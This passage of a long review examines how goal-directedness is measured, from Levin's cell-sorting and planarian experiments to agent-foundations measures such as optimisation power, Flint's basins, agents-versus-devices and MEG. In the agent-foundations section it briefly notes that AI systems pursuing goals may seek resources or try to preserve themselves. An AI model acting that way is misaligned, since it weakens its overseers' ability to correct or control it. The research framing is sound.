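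Zhang and colleagues measured the proportion of cells whose neighbour followed the same rule. When two rules are assigned at random, this proportion starts at about 0.5, rises to a peak during sorting, and then returns to about 0.5 because the final order depends only on the numbers. As a control, they ran arrays in which the two groups of cells had different labels but followed the same rule.

| Mixture | Peak clustering | Peak in the control |
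|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The control peaks are the right comparison, not 0.5, because the proportion fluctuates during a run and its highest value will usually be above its average even if nothing is pulling the groups together. Measured this way, the extra clustering is between 0.04 and 0.12. The difference is still statistically significant in the tests that Zhang and colleagues report, but it is much smaller than the increase from 0.5 to 0.72 suggests.

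Levin asks in the conversation with Friston whether cells might in effect prefer neighbours of their own type because these are more predictable. A difference in speed is a simpler explanation for the clustering. Selection sort needs less than half as many swaps as the other two methods, so its cells may reach their part of the array early and gather there until the slower cells arrive. Zhang and colleagues tested this by using each number from 1 to 10 ten times, so that cells with equal values could stay together in the finished array. In both mixtures that included selection sort, clustering lasted to the end, at 0.65 with bubble sort and 0.70 with insertion sort. In the mixture of bubble and insertion sort, it peaked after only 13% of the run. Zhang and colleagues accept that speed could explain this pattern. Slowing the selection cells until both groups took equally long would be a more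 direct test, because a preference for predictable neighbours should survive the change.

Critics outside the academic journals have questioned whether the clustering is surprising. Hall (2026), in *Ep 259* of the podcast ToKCast, criticizes Levin's presentation of the sorting work. In a forum post prompted by that episode, *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim argues that giving each number its own rule turns a familiar program into a different system, a population of simple agents, and that researchers have known for decades that such populations form unexpected patterns. This is a fair objection to calling the clustering a hidden ability of the original programs, which have no separate cells to cluster. It does not apply to the dips in sortedness, because the centrally controlled versions have them too. For insertion sort, D differed between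 the two versions by an average of only 0.03.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the clustering may aim for a particular value, such as 0.69. For that value to be a goal, the array would have to return to it after a disturbance, as well as reach similar values in repeated runs. The researchers did not break up the clusters partway through a run to see whether they would form again.

They did test what happens when the cells' built-in goals conflict, by making one group sort upwards and the other downwards. No array became fully sorted in either direction. When bubble cells sorted upwards and insertion cells downwards, sortedness settled at about 74%. When selection cells sorted downwards and insertion cells upwards, it settled at about 38%. In both cases the insertion cells did worse than the other group, as their rule would lead one to expect, because an insertion cell has to wait until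 everything to its left is in order and the other group keeps disturbing that order.

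## How is problem-solving skill measured in cells and tissues, and what does it explain?

A sorting program has a known goal and a short list of possible moves. Levin and his colleagues also describe living cells and tissues in terms of goals and moves, which researchers have to discover by experiment. They call a system's skill at reaching its goal *intelligence*, and have recently tried to quantify it.

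### Spaces of genes and shapes

*Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* (Fields and Levin, 2022) extends the idea of movement from physical space to any collection of states with some notion of distance between them. A cell that switches genes on and off moves through a space of possible patterns of gene activity. A tissue that regrows a lost part moves through *morphospace*, the space of possible body shapes. On this view, intelligence is competence at navigating such a space, meaning the ability to reach the same goal by different routes when circumstances change.

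*Mind Everywhere* gives the example of a newt's kidney tubule. Cells normally build the tubule by signalling to one another, but if extra copies of the newt's DNA make the cells much larger, they can build it in the same shape by bending their internal skeletons instead.

The framework places few limits on what counts as navigation. Fields and Levin treat an implanted insulin pump as a simple robot moving through a space of physiological states. They also let different observers describe the same system using different spaces, and judge each description by how well it helps to predict and control the system. This is reasonable for a working hypothesis, but it makes systems hard to compare. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin estimates intelligence by how well a system reaches good regions of its space without getting caught in a local optimum. As with the sorting arrays,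 whether a route counts as a detour depends on how distance is measured, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between the shapes of two half-grown heads.

*Collective intelligence* adds that a higher level of organisation can reshape the energy landscape of its parts and then let them move through it without further direction. The learned links in the four-unit network also did this. But Watson scored the result by the original constraints between the parts, whereas Fields and Levin ask whether a system reaches the states that it prefers. By their standard, a tissue could do well by reaching its preferred states even if this increased the conflict among its cells.

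### The cognitive light cone

A system's *cognitive light cone* is the size, in space and time, of the goals it can pursue. Levin borrows the term from physics, where the light cone of an event is the region of space and time that light from the event could reach. *Mind Everywhere* also describes the cognitive light cone as the region in which a departure from the goal can prompt the system to correct that departure. A single cell may correct only its own chemistry, while the tissue of a flatworm replaces a missing head over several weeks.

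Levin argues that cells enlarge their light cones by joining together. Many animal cells have gap junctions, channels that connect the inside of one cell directly to the inside of the next. Cells can share physiological traces of past events through these channels. According to *Mind Everywhere*, the connected cells then build the same internal model and act as one larger agent, such as an embryo.

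The main evidence comes from planarians, flatworms that can regrow almost any part of their bodies. If a researcher cuts off a planarian's head and tail, the middle fragment normally grows one new head. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) describes experiments that changed the pattern of voltages in the worm's body using an ionophore, a chemical that carries ions across cell membranes. The treated worms still had one head and looked normal, but when researchers cut them, the fragments grew two heads, and did so again in later rounds of cutting. The voltage pattern therefore affected what the tissue would build after an injury without changing the shape of the uncut worm.

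Closing the gap junctions with drugs can also produce worms with two heads. This supports the idea that connections between cells influence what the tissue builds, but it is weak evidence that the connections enlarge the cells' goals. If they did, cells without them should pursue smaller goals, yet these cells built a second head as large as the first. The drugs may have closed the junctions only partly or temporarily. The drugs also stop ions and small molecules from passing between cells, which could affect growth in many ways.

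A more direct test would be to disturb the tissue at increasing distances and record where it stops making corrections, first with the cells connected and then with them disconnected. This would measure the size of the light cone, but not problem-solving skill. A city's heating network, for example, can correct temperatures over many kilometres but is no better at solving problems than a household thermostat.

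### Comparing a search with chance

To measure skill, Chis-Ciure and Levin compare a system with a blind searcher. They first describe the problem as

P = ⟨S, O, C, E, H⟩

where S is the set of possible states, O the available moves, C the moves that physical limits rule out, E the score of each state, and H the horizon, or how many steps ahead the system can look. The search efficiency is then

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

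where τ_agent is the average cost at which the system reaches its goal and τ_blind is the average cost for a random walker with the same moves and limits. A K of 0 means that the system does no better than chance, and each additional point means that it is ten times more efficient. Chis-Ciure and Levin intend the cost to be physical work, but both of their examples use time instead. That is safe only if the system and the random walker use energy at the same rate.

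Their first example is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which follows a chemical called cyclic AMP to a food patch 100 µm (ten cell lengths) away. They estimate the blind time as L²/D, where L is the distance and D describes how quickly amoebae spread out when they crawl at random. With D between 30 and 40 µm² per minute, this gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They estimate that an amoeba following the chemical takes about 100 seconds, which is 150 to 200 times faster, so K is between 2.18 and 2.30.

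The 100 seconds may be too short. Chis-Ciure and Levin also report that the amoeba extends a pseudopod, a temporary foot about 3 µm long, roughly every 15 seconds. If each pseudopod moved the cell forward by its full length, the journey would take about 500 seconds, and K would be between 1.48 and 1.60.

The blind time is even less certain. L²/D is roughly how long a random walker takes to get 100 µm from where it started, but a blind amoeba has to find the food, and it may wander off in the wrong direction. Suppose the food is a round patch of radius a at the centre of a round dish of radius R. A random walker that starts at distance L from the centre takes an average time of

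T = (R²/2D) ln(L/a) − (L² − a²)/4D

to find it. The table uses D = 35 µm² per minute and a = 10 µm, and keeps the amoeba's own time at 100 seconds.

| What the blind amoeba has to do | Average time (seconds) | K |
|---|---|---|
| Get 100 µm away in any direction | 4,300 | 1.6 |
| Published estimate, L²/D | 17,000 | 2.2 |
| Find the patch in a dish of radius 0.2 mm | 75,000 | 2.9 |
| Find the patch in a dish of radius 1 mm | 2,000,000 | 4.3 |

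Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is "only as good as the null model", and calculate that another common formula would lower it by 0.3, which they consider a small change. But in the table, the amoeba's K rises by 1.4 when the dish gets wider, even though the amoeba behaves the same way.

The horizon H does not appear in the formula for K, but Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate it too. They give the amoeba a horizon of about one step of 0.3 seconds, the time cyclic AMP takes to diffuse across the cell. For planarians, they use a six-hour phase of the stem cells' division cycle, or about 22,000 one-second steps. They describe the difference as an expansion in predictive depth, but a slow process need not involve prediction, and neither estimate comes from an experiment on whether the organism anticipates anything.

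### A flatworm in barium

Their second example is a planarian in a solution of barium chloride, which blocks the channels that carry potassium through cell membranes. In about 83% of worms, the head degenerates within 72 hours. If the worms stay in the solution, they begin to grow a new head after about 15 days, and by day 37 the head is complete and tolerates barium. Fields and Levin point out that planarians do not encounter barium in the wild, so they cannot have evolved a specific response to it. The tolerance disappears after 30 days in fresh water, so it is not a permanent genetic change.

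Fields and Levin report that the new heads differ from ordinary ones in the activity of only a handful of genes. Chis-Ciure and Levin put the number at about 2,700, or 1.98% of the coding sequences measured. They suppose that tolerance requires a joint change in ten of these, which can be chosen in about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways. If each of the worm's 100,000 or so stem cells tried one combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K is about 21. (They also describe the saving as ten-billion-fold, but their figures imply 10²¹.)

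They call this estimate conservative, but the result depends mostly on the assumption that ten genes have to change. The same calculation with other numbers gives the following values.

| Genes that must change together | Time to try every combination | K |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 3 | 112 years | 3.0 |
| 5 | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21.3 |

The new heads produce a channel called TRPMα, and blocking TRPM channels removes the tolerance. This suggests that the channel is necessary for the tolerance, but it isn't evidence that nine other genes are also necessary.

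The calculation also departs from the definition of K by counting the time needed to try every combination, whereas a blind searcher can stop at the first one that works. If 100,000 cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, they would try about 3 million in 37 days. If one combination in 3 million worked, blind search would take about as long as the worm did, and K would be close to zero despite the 10²⁷ possibilities. Nobody has measured what fraction of the combinations work, so the value of 21 is not a lower limit.

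Fields and Levin suggest that planarians recognise barium as an instance of a familiar problem, rather than adapting to it by trial and error. They argue that the worm's cells are replaced too slowly for one lucky cell to repopulate the head, as a resistant bacterium might take over a colony. Many kinds of stress change the voltage across cell membranes, and the cells may react to this change, whatever its cause, with a response that evolved for other stresses. In that case, the worm never has to search through 10²⁷ combinations, and a high K partly reflects natural selection in its ancestors.

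### Can one scale rank every system?

The size of a problem can change K even when the searcher's skill stays the same. Chis-Ciure and Levin hope to place amoebas, planarians and the vertebrate cortex on the same scale, and say that K automatically adjusts for the difficulty of the task, but a sorting program is a simple counterexample to that claim. A blind searcher that swapped random neighbours would need on the order of 100!, or about 10¹⁵⁸, swaps to sort 100 numbers. Bubble sort needs about 2,475, which gives it a K of about 155, far above the planarian's 21. When the same program sorts only ten numbers, its K is about 5, because blind search needs far fewer swaps to sort a shorter list.

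They also propose adding up K over the stages of a search to find where the intelligence lies. This works only if the ratios for the stages multiply, a condition they state. When stages follow one another, their costs usually add instead. Suppose each of two stages takes a blind searcher 1,000 seconds and the agent 10 seconds. K is 2 for each stage, but the overall ratio is 2,000/20 = 100, so K for the whole search is also 2, not the sum of 4.

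The measure is most reliable when it compares two versions of a system on the same task, such as an ordinary amoeba and one with damaged receptors. The blind search time is the same for both and cancels out, so an experimenter could compare how long the two amoebas took without estimating the blind search time.

### Evolution with cells that correct errors

Even without a universal scale, researchers can study how the problem-solving skill of cells affects something else, such as the speed of evolution. Hartl, Risi and Levin (2024) tested this in *Evolutionary Implications of Self-Assembling Cybernetic Materials with Collective Problem-Solving Intelligence* by simulating embryos as 8 × 8 grids of cells that had to form the pattern of the Czech flag.

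Every cell in an embryo runs the same small neural network, which takes the states of adjacent cells as input and outputs a proposed change to the cell's own state. One part of the genome sets the cells' starting states, and another sets the network's weights. After a fixed number of steps, the program scores each embryo by how much its pattern differs from the flag, and uses the scores to produce the next generation of genomes. The weights stay fixed while an embryo develops, so its cells do not learn during that time.

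The main variable is the probability that a cell carries out the change it proposes. At 0, the genome has to specify the entire flag in the starting states because the cells never act, while at 1 the cells carry out every change and can build and repair the pattern themselves. Hartl and colleagues also varied the amount of noise and gave cells extra copies of the decision-making part of the network, averaging the copies' outputs.

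Evolution produced the flag pattern much faster when it acted on cells that built the pattern than when the genome had to encode it directly. The evolved cells also coped well with changes to the simulation's settings and targets.

A simple calculation suggests one reason correction could help. If noise gives each of the 64 cells a 1% chance of ending up wrong, a perfect genome produces a perfect flag only 53% of the time (0.99⁶⁴). If the cells correct nine out of ten errors, the figure rises to 94%. The score then becomes a better guide to the quality of the correcting network but a worse guide to the starting states, because the cells may repair a poor start before selection can act on it.

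The cells' ability to act brings a second advantage. All 64 cells share a network, so one mutation in its weights can change the whole pattern at once, while a mutation in one cell's starting state directly changes only that cell. Making cells more likely to act therefore increases both the shared network's influence and the amount of error correction. Comparing these cells with ones that follow a shared building plan but ignore errors would separate the two effects.

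*Darwin's agential materials* stresses that this research does not require evolution itself to have a goal. In the simulation, the researchers chose the flag, and the rest came from mutation and selection.

### What does calling something an agent explain?

Hartl and colleagues describe their cells as agents, but one could describe everything the cells do as networks correcting errors. DiFrisco and Gawne make a general objection of this kind in *Biological agency* (2025). They prefer to explain goal-directed behaviour by evolved feedback mechanisms rather than by agency, and they deny that the concept of agency has produced a research programme. In their view, calling a system an agent names the behaviour that biologists need to explain but doesn't explain it.

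For example, saying that the planarian in barium grew a tolerant head because it was trying to restore its head mostly repeats what we wanted to explain. But the finding that tolerance depends on TRPM channels identifies part of the cause.

Bourrat and Barron take a position between the critics and Levin by separating two questions. The first is whether something is a candidate for having goals, which they decide with the relocation test. Many cells and whole colonies pass this test, and organs mostly fail it. The second question is whether explaining something in terms of goals is useful. A heart is a poor candidate for having goals, but saying that it is *for* pumping blood is useful because a full account of its mechanics would fill a book. A bacterium passes the test, but an account of how it regulates its genes may not need to mention goals.

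The test can even distinguish between pieces of DNA. Retrotransposons are stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome. Some carry the instructions for all the proteins they need to do this, which makes them candidates for passing the test. Others depend on proteins that the first kind produces, so whether they pass depends on what else is in the cell.

Tissues generally survive poorly on their own. A skin graft, for example, dies unless it gets a blood supply. But a fragment of a planarian can survive alone and grow into a complete worm. The planarian experiments may therefore tell us less about tissues in general than about an animal whose fragments are already nearly organisms.

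Levin and David Resnik use a weaker standard in *Mind Everywhere*, requiring only persistence and plasticity. By this standard, a salamander's regrowing limb has its own goal. Bourrat and Barron would be more likely to attribute the goal to the salamander, and they warn against assigning to a part a goal that belongs only to the whole. They think talking about goals too freely can mislead research. Biologists once believed that worker bees existed to serve the queen and raise her offspring, and this neat explanation kept them from seeing that the workers collectively control her.

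### How Levin and others reply

Levin and Resnik agree that every case of goal-directed behaviour has a physical mechanism. They argue that the mechanism is easy to describe after a discovery, and that what matters is which way of thinking leads to the discovery. They say that the known properties of genes and proteins were not enough to reveal the tissue abilities in their examples, and that researchers found these abilities by applying ideas from the study of minds.

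This answers the charge that there is no research programme, but it is hard to verify. The experiments on two-headed worms show that altering voltages can change what a tissue builds, but someone interested only in electrical signals between cells might have tried the same experiments. Levin and Resnik themselves say that whether an approach is fruitful becomes clear only over decades.

They therefore suggest a quicker test, which compares the experimenter's effort with the result. In one experiment they cite, a 24-hour treatment led a leg to regrow over a year and a half. They take such efficiency as a sign that the experimenter has found the right level at which to deal with the tissue. But efficiency alone does not show problem-solving, because a single push can topple a long row of dominoes. To find evidence of problem-solving, an experimenter would have to introduce an obstacle, for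 instance by injuring the leg partway through its regrowth, and see whether the cells still complete it.

Levin and Resnik also compare their opponents to someone who denies that algorithms exist and insists on explaining a computer entirely by the equations of electromagnetism. The comparison works against anyone who accepts only the lowest level of explanation, but not against DiFrisco and Gawne, because a feedback mechanism is already a higher-level description that biologists can use without tracking every molecule.

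Other critics object to applying words such as "memory" and "cognition" to cells. Chis-Ciure and Levin discuss the philosopher Fred Adams, who holds that cognition requires internal states that can represent and misrepresent things. They reply that the voltage pattern in a treated planarian represents a two-headed body while the worm still has one head. But a thermostat set to 20°C in a room at 15°C also stores a temperature that the room has not reached, so a stored target is not sufficient for cognition in Adams's sense. Chis-Ciure and Levin also cite a review by Loy and colleagues (2021), which found that experiments on associative learning in single-celled organisms have clear limitations and that some results have not been replicated. They accept that such claims are difficult to test, but remain optimistic about the field.

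Watson is in a better position to answer DiFrisco and Gawne, because he can agree that agency is something to be explained, and he explains it by a learning process made up of ordinary mechanisms. His account also suggests experiments, such as repeatedly shaking one network of yielding springs and leaving another undisturbed. DiFrisco and Gawne could reply that such experiments come from the model of learning rather than the concept of agency.

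The barium experiments suggest a way to test whether it is useful to describe planarians as solving problems. If the worms treat barium as an instance of a familiar problem, then worms that have already adapted to another chemical with the same effect on membrane voltage should adapt to barium faster than worms that have not. If they did, the problem-solving description would have led to a new finding, and researchers would then have to look for how the worms' cells detect the change in voltage.

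## How does agent foundations define and measure goal-directedness?

DiFrisco and Gawne doubt that the concept of agency helps biologists, but researchers who study artificial systems want to use it to predict what AI systems will do and to steer them. *Agent foundations* is their theory of what an ideal or artificial agent is. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) say in *Discovering Agents* that they want a formal theory because a system that competently pursues a goal may behave badly in conditions its designers did not foresee. It may also seek resources or try to preserve itself, because these help with almost any goal.

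The theory usually describes an agent by a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a *utility function*, a numerical score for outcomes. An ideal agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility. Real systems fall short of this ideal, so a measure of goal-directedness has to distinguish a system that pursues a goal badly from one that has no goal. The accounts in this field don't start from the list of parts and their tendencies that Watson's measure uses, but the observer has to supply something else for each of them.

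### How unlikely is an outcome this good?

If a system steers the world towards what it prefers, the result should be better by its own standards than chance would produce. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) turns this into a number. The observer ranks all the possible outcomes, counts those at least as good as the one that occurred, and divides by the total:

optimisation power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good / all outcomes)

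Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that would have been good enough. An outcome in the best quarter scores 2 bits, and one in the best thousandth scores about 10. Putting ten cards in order scores about 22 bits, because only one of their 3,628,800 arrangements is correct.

The observer has to supply the ranking, and a bad choice makes the score worthless. Suppose 30 coin tosses produce an irregular sequence of heads and tails. If we assume a mind that wanted exactly this sequence, the outcome scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that we should assume a mind only if stating what it wants and how powerful it is shortens our description of what happens. Here it doesn't, since it takes 30 bits to state which sequence the mind wanted. He adds that describing a system by its aims works best when we can't predict its intermediate steps but can predict where they will end.

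The score ignores how a system reaches its outcome. Someone who tries a million random arrangements and keeps the best will typically score about 20 bits without any skill. Readers raised this problem in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, along with other counterexamples. One is an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next toss. It can never score more than about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then searches the universe to make sure the coin is gone. Another comment compares two ways of producing ten million binary digits. Making them all identical scores 9,999,999 bits and takes a few lines of code, while making them encode a pleasant song scores less and is much harder.

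Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to someone who can see the solution, and that a searcher trying random outputs would find it the harder of the two. He is right, but this means the score describes the task more than the system that performed it. Like search efficiency, the score rises when the same program sorts a longer list.

Yudkowsky also treats a high score as evidence that some optimiser was at work. One commenter pointed out that this depends on which optimisers might have been present. If every plausible one would have reached at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though an outcome at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 attempts.

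### Systems that return to a target

Optimisation power also doesn't identify what did the optimising. Daniel Filan noted that some definitions of optimisation would count a bottle cap as an optimiser, because it keeps water molecules in a small set of positions. He asked whether a person's liver optimises for making money, since the person would earn nothing without it.

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, responds by giving up the search for a separate optimiser. He considers a whole physical system, including whatever is acting and whatever it acts on, and looks at where the system tends to go. His definition is in words, but one can write its main condition as

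if x(0) is in B, then x(t) ends up in T, where T is much smaller than B

Here x(t) is the configuration of the system at time t, B is the basin and T is the set of target configurations. The system must also reach T if something disturbs it on the way. A team of builders with materials and a blueprint meets the condition, because the builders will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. A satellite does not, because a push leaves it in a new orbit. The bottle cap also fails, because it only keeps the molecules where they already were, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return.

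Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by lowering (x² − 2)². At each step, it adds the following amount to its estimate x:

−0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, it still reaches 1.414. The basin is smaller than Flint takes it to be, since he includes every number that the computer can store. From −1 the program goes to −1.414, from 0 it doesn't move, and from 100 it jumps to about −3,900 and then moves further away with every step. The mistake doesn't affect the definition, but it shows how easy it is to overestimate a basin without testing it.

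Flint compares optimising systems in three respects. *Robustness* is the range of disturbances a system can withstand. A ball rolling into a valley can still reach the bottom after a push, but a ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom can also get past a barrier. *Duality* is how far one can separate the optimiser from what it acts on. This is easy for a robot moving a vase but impossible for a growing tree. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory could do this, whereas giving a tree differently shaped leaves would require changing the DNA in all its cells.

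Flint's definition deliberately includes the marble in a bowl. He also places all the local minima of a bumpy valley in the target set, so his account does not depend on which one the ball reaches, whereas Watson's depends entirely on it.

Kenton and colleagues object that Flint leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent. They argue that retargetability doesn't settle this, because changing almost any part of a system changes where it ends up. Flint thinks the question often has no answer, much as it makes no sense to ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. Flint's view is convincing for a tree but less helpful to an engineer who has to decide which component of an AI system to monitor or change.

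### Goals against mechanisms

Dennett's intentional stance suggests treating a system as an agent when a goal explains its behaviour better than a mechanism does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, formalised this as a choice between two hypotheses. A *device* responds to its inputs according to a rule, while an *agent* picks the actions that best serve some goal, perhaps with occasional mistakes. If the observer considers both equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

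P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + M)

where G is the probability that an agent would behave in this way, averaged over all the goals that the observer considers, and M is the corresponding average over mechanisms.

A mechanical description suits a falling stone better than a goal does, because Newton's laws predict the stone's parabolic path and saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. A goal better describes the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo. The network only reacts to the position on the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than its long list of weights. Orseau and colleagues agree with Dennett that a thermostat is a borderline case, because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

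They tried the formula on a triangle moving through a grid that contained four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. The possible mechanisms chose each move based on the previous move and the contents of the square ahead. The table gives −ln M and −ln G for each path. Lower values mean a better explanation, and a difference of one changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| Behaviour of the triangle | Mechanism | Goal |
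|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The third row shows that a system can pursue a goal inefficiently and still look like an agent. The triangle took nearly twice as long as it needed to, but the odds in favour of a goal are almost 100,000 to 1, because few mechanisms of this kind would have found the balloon at all.

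Other rows depend on which hypotheses the observer allowed. The value of 30.3 for the triangle that changed direction assumes that agents can switch goals. With a fixed goal, the value is 92.1 and the mechanism is the better explanation. The random walker has a 92% probability of being a device, but only because the observer had no third option. Guessing each of the 100 moves at random gives 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than the value for either explanation.

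An observer could avoid choosing the hypotheses by hand by considering every possible program and giving shorter ones more weight. But some of those programs take a goal and work out how to reach it, so a "mechanism" could contain a complete agent. However long one watched, the mechanical explanation would then never be worse than the goal-based one by more than the penalty for the planning program's length. Orseau and colleagues also consider giving less weight to slow programs. Then almost everything might look like an agent, because the goal hypothesis isn't penalized for the time its planning takes, so they suggest an extra penalty on complicated goals. The observer must also choose the size of that penalty.

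### Would it act differently if the world were different?

Kenton and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow as well as a purpose-built plug, but the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They propose instead that a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

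Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on an icy floor. It ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.70

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, so that q = 0.1, the two chances swap and the mouse should choose left. The same happens if q stays at 0.9 but the ice reverses three quarters of the mouse's moves, so that p = 0.25. A mouse that finds out about such a change and switches sides is an agent, while one that always goes right is not, even though both did equally well before the change.

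In the formal version, ordinary variables describe what happens on one trial, such as where the mouse goes. *Mechanism variables* describe the rules behind those events, here p, q and the mouse's policy. The experimenter changes p or q, gives the mouse many trials to learn about the change, and records whether its policy changes too. Moving the cheese once after the mouse has finished learning would not test this, because the mouse could not have known about the move.

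A thermostat alone does not count as an agent, because it does not adapt when its actions have different effects. If an engineer rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for most programs that learn from rewards. The training process adapts, but developers usually freeze the program after training, so the finished program does not adapt.

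They regard this as an insight into simple agents, which get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. Desmond similarly argues that when natural selection has fixed a response, selection explains it, not the organism. A language model is harder to classify because its weights stay the same after training, yet it may act differently when its prompt describes different consequences. *Discovering Agents* has nevertheless influenced work on such systems, and *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on this test.

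Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, later criticised its definition in work with other colleagues. The definition does not specify what makes something a mechanism variable, and one can draw the same causal model with or without such variables. For a mouse looking for cheese, the test finds an agent in only one of the two drawings. The test also gives only a yes or a no, so a mouse that adapts slightly and one that adapts perfectly both pass.

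### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

That criticism appears in MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which replaces the yes or no with a score. A system is goal-directed to the extent that assuming it has a certain utility function helps to predict what it does. Since a system may be more or less competent, the observer needs a prediction for every level of competence. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume nothing about the system beyond its goal and its skill. For a single decision, this policy is

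π_β(d) = exp(βU(d)) / Σ exp(βU(d′))

where U(d) is the expected utility of action d and the sum runs over all the available actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes almost certain. They then find the β that best predicts the system's actual choices and compare it with random guessing:

MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(D) − log(1/n)]

where D is the action that the system takes and n is the number of actions available. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

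Consider a mouse that sees a piece of cheese on its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best β is ln 2, because exp(β) is then 2, exp(−β) is ½, and 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. With logarithms to base 2, the average log probability of the mouse's choices is 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = −0.72. Random guessing gives −1, so the score is 0.28 bits. For any two-way choice, the score is 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of a choice made with probability p. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which turn 0.28 into 0.19 and the maximum of 1 into 0.69.)

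| Probability of going towards the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 |

The table is symmetrical because a mouse that always avoids the cheese is as predictable as one that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this symmetry because neither result is likely to be an accident, and note that one could make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

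Multiplying all the utilities by ten does not change the score, and a system scores zero for outcomes it cannot affect. But the maximum score grows with the number of decisions. A mouse that makes ten separate choices, each correct with probability 0.8, scores 2.8 bits, while a perfect mouse with one choice scores 1 bit. The score therefore measures how much evidence there is for a goal, and systems can be compared fairly only on the same task.

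MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. An optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but 18.9 when it was a region four squares long. More policies succeed at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. When the researchers instead used a neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function, the score for the larger region was 35.4. The agent always went to the nearest part of the region, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better than the real goal did.

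Random mistakes lower the score sharply. An otherwise optimal policy with a 10% chance of moving at random scored only 2.4 for the real reward. This is probably because the formula models a goal-directed agent as making serious mistakes less often than minor ones. An agent that steps off a cliff as often as it takes a harmless extra step fits this pattern badly, although one could reasonably describe it as a goal-directed agent whose movements are unreliable.

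The choice of target matters even more. Any system that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score when the target is its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would therefore not be very informative. If the target leaves out the variable that the system is actually optimising, the score can be misleadingly low.

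The measure also fails to rule out lucky accidents like the rock in the pipe. In a house where the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that can only turn right scores a full bit. Moving the cheese would show that the mouse can't adjust. MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest, but have not yet tried, calculating the score after the kind of changes Kenton and colleagues use.

### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

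Each of these accounts depends on a choice by the observer, such as a ranking of outcomes, a list of possible goals or a set of variables. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is unavoidable. They split the conditions for agency in *Defining Agency* into four and argue that whether a system meets each one depends on a prior commitment. Together these commitments make up a *reference frame*.

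The first condition is a boundary. Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on how the person uses it. In a learning program, one could draw the boundary around the whole neural network or only its last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite a proof that this choice affects important quantities as well as which policy is optimal.

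A system must also be the source of its actions. A bird seems to be the source of its flapping, unlike a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. Kenton and colleagues offer a way to identify such sources, but they acknowledge that the result depends on which variables the causal model includes.

Whether a system has a goal is no easier to settle. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A utility function that gives every outcome zero fits any behaviour. Dismissing such goals as meaningless requires a further principle, for example that a goal must be simple or help with prediction.

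The last condition is that the system adapts its behaviour to its inputs. This can mean responding differently to different inputs, or changing its response to the same input over time. A fixed policy adapts only in the first sense, as does the thermostat with the reversed heater.

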